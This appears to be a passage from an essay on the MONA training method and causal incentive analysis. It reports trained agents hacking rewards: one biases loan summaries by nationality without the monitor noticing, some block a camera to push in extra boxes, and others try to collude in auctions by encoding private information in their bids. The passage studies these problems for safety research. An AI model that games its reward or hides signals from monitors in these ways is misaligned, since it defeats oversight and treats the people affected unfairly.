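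In the second environment, the agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is roughly what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and the monitor almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

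The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original data, agents given ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. For agents trained with MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

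In the main language-model comparisons, both methods received the same feedback on each step within each environment, so those results are good evidence that the shorter horizon prevented the hacking. But the theorem shows only that MONA removes an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues note that a short-sighted agent can still begin a long reward hack by accident if the first step also earns immediate reward. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand, and the researchers do not recommend it for current systems.

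### When the approver also learns

The approval in these experiments came from a fixed language model or a fixed calculation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that approval must not depend on the actual results of the agent's actions. In one variant of the loan experiment, they based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy's decision through the summary's tone, and its own decisions depended on nationality again. The path test explains this because a path now runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval.

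The MONA paper does not analyse an approver that developers keep retraining on the agent's behaviour. Its other results suggest that such an approver could undo the protection entirely if it learns from outcomes. The paper proves that if approval equals the later reward that some existing policy would obtain, MONA produces a policy that earns at least as much measured reward as the existing one. Refitting the approver to the new policy and repeating the process is policy iteration, a standard way of finding the policy with the highest long-term reward, whether or not that policy is a hack.

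A simplified version of Camera Dropbox shows how this could happen. Suppose each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and the approver predicts how many more points the current policy will earn after each action.

| Approver trained on | Score for pushing a box in | Score for blocking the camera |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that wanders about after blocking the camera | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A policy that pushes in both boxes after blocking it | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

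At first, the agent pushes in one box, as intended. If it sometimes blocks the camera while exploring, it learns to push in both boxes after that, because each box earns an immediate point. The refitted approver then predicts 2 points after blocking, so the agent starts to block the camera deliberately. Although each update optimises only one step ahead, the approver has become a critic, and the pair pursues long-term reward like any other actor-critic system.

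The inference is weaker for an approver that learns only from people's judgments of whether actions look sensible. Its approval of an action has no direct link to the action's later results, but the agent's actions become training data that affect how the next approver scores the agent. An ordinary MONA update treats the current approver as fixed, so the incentive to influence the next one stays hidden. Theorem 3.1 still holds for its diagram, which has no node for refitting the approver, but it does not rule out this influence if another process, such as an outer loop, rewards it.

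Heath tested learned approvers. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. With the best version, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the result to too little optimisation. An agent that rarely completes the task gives little evidence about whether a capable one would hack. None of the approval methods Heath compared refitted the approver as the policy changed.

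### Testing the learning algorithm

A diagram can leave out the process that reveals an incentive, so developers can also test the learning algorithm directly. The clearest case for doing so comes from the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues, in which an outer loop led short-sighted learners to cooperate. MONA agents are similarly short-sighted, so multi-step reward hacking might return if a developer used MONA and then kept the agents that earned the most reward over whole episodes.

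Such tests take few resources and do not require a correct diagram, but a system may pass only because the learner failed to find the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try to coordinate, sometimes by encoding private information in their opening bids, and earned more when they did. But they always went back to competing, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. A developer who saw only the final behaviour could have missed that the agents had an incentive to collude.

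### Training incentives and what a network wants

All these repairs concern what training rewards, but a trained network may pursue a different goal. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is a well-known statement of this objection. Reward changes a network's parameters during training, but the resulting network need not represent reward or try to obtain it. For example, the game-playing agent rewarded for reaching the coin learned to run right instead.

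If the objection is right, the presence or absence of a control incentive does not show whether the finished network will try to control something. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a network may try without such an incentive, writing that a model with an instilled "character" may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning does not encourage. A MONA agent could therefore keep a harmful goal from earlier training.

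Conclusions about the training process still hold, and Kenton and colleagues usually treat that process as the agent. An actor-critic pair that keeps learning will still adapt when someone rewires the levers, whatever goal, if any, the actor has learned. Some evidence also suggests that changing the incentives can change an established habit. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training in Camera Dropbox with a policy that always hacked the reward, and that policy learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new one did. It was a small network in a simple environment, so the result may not apply to a large language model with goals from many stages of training.

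### Agency and the choice of frame

A second objection is that whether something is an agent depends on the frame in which an observer describes it, as Abel and colleagues argued in 2025. Causal incentive theory supports this, since the discovery algorithm's labels depend on which variables the experimenter lists. For example, an actor-critic pair can be labelled as one agent or two.

This undermines any claim about how many agents a system really contains. It also means that finding no agent is not a safety result unless the developer states which variables the test included and which parts could retrain. Otherwise, a developer could choose a frame that hides the problem.

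Predictions about what the system will do depend less on the observer's choice of description. The one-agent and two-agent descriptions of the lever system both predict that the retrained pair will turn the lamp green after the wires are swapped, whereas the critic-only diagram leads to the wrong prediction. One description can therefore be better than another even if none is uniquely correct, and the conclusion that the pair seeks control over the lamp does not depend on how many agents an observer counts.

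### Goals in the observer's description

Even when observers agree on a frame, they may disagree about the goal. In 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard raised the possibility that goal-directedness lies in the observer's description rather than in the system. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that behaviour generally does not identify a unique reward function. An observer who sees the trained pair pull the right lever could say that the pair's goal is the right lever, a green lamp or a high reward.

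Experiments can eliminate some of these descriptions. If experimenters swap the wires and the retrained pair moves to the left lever, it was not pursuing the right lever for its own sake. If a red lamp then starts to bring the higher reward and the pair learns to turn the lamp red, it was not pursuing green. Other descriptions will always remain. For example, a pair that maximises reward behaves exactly like one that maximises twice the reward plus five, but this difference doesn't affect which variables either pair would try to control.

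The objection is strongest against claims about motives, such as the claim that a generator is sabotaging its discriminator or that image translators are concealing something. It would overturn these claims if the only evidence is that the description fits the behaviour. It is weaker against the path test, because the developer takes the utility from the training objective instead of guessing it from behaviour.

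Collective agents are a harder case, since nobody writes an objective for the group. But the definition Jørgensen and colleagues use requires only that describing the group as one agent yields correct predictions. Someone who thinks that goals exist only in descriptions can accept this definition, along with the proof that the actor-critic pair acts to increase reward. They would reject the further claim that the pair has a goal in the way a person does, but the safety argument does not depend on that claim.
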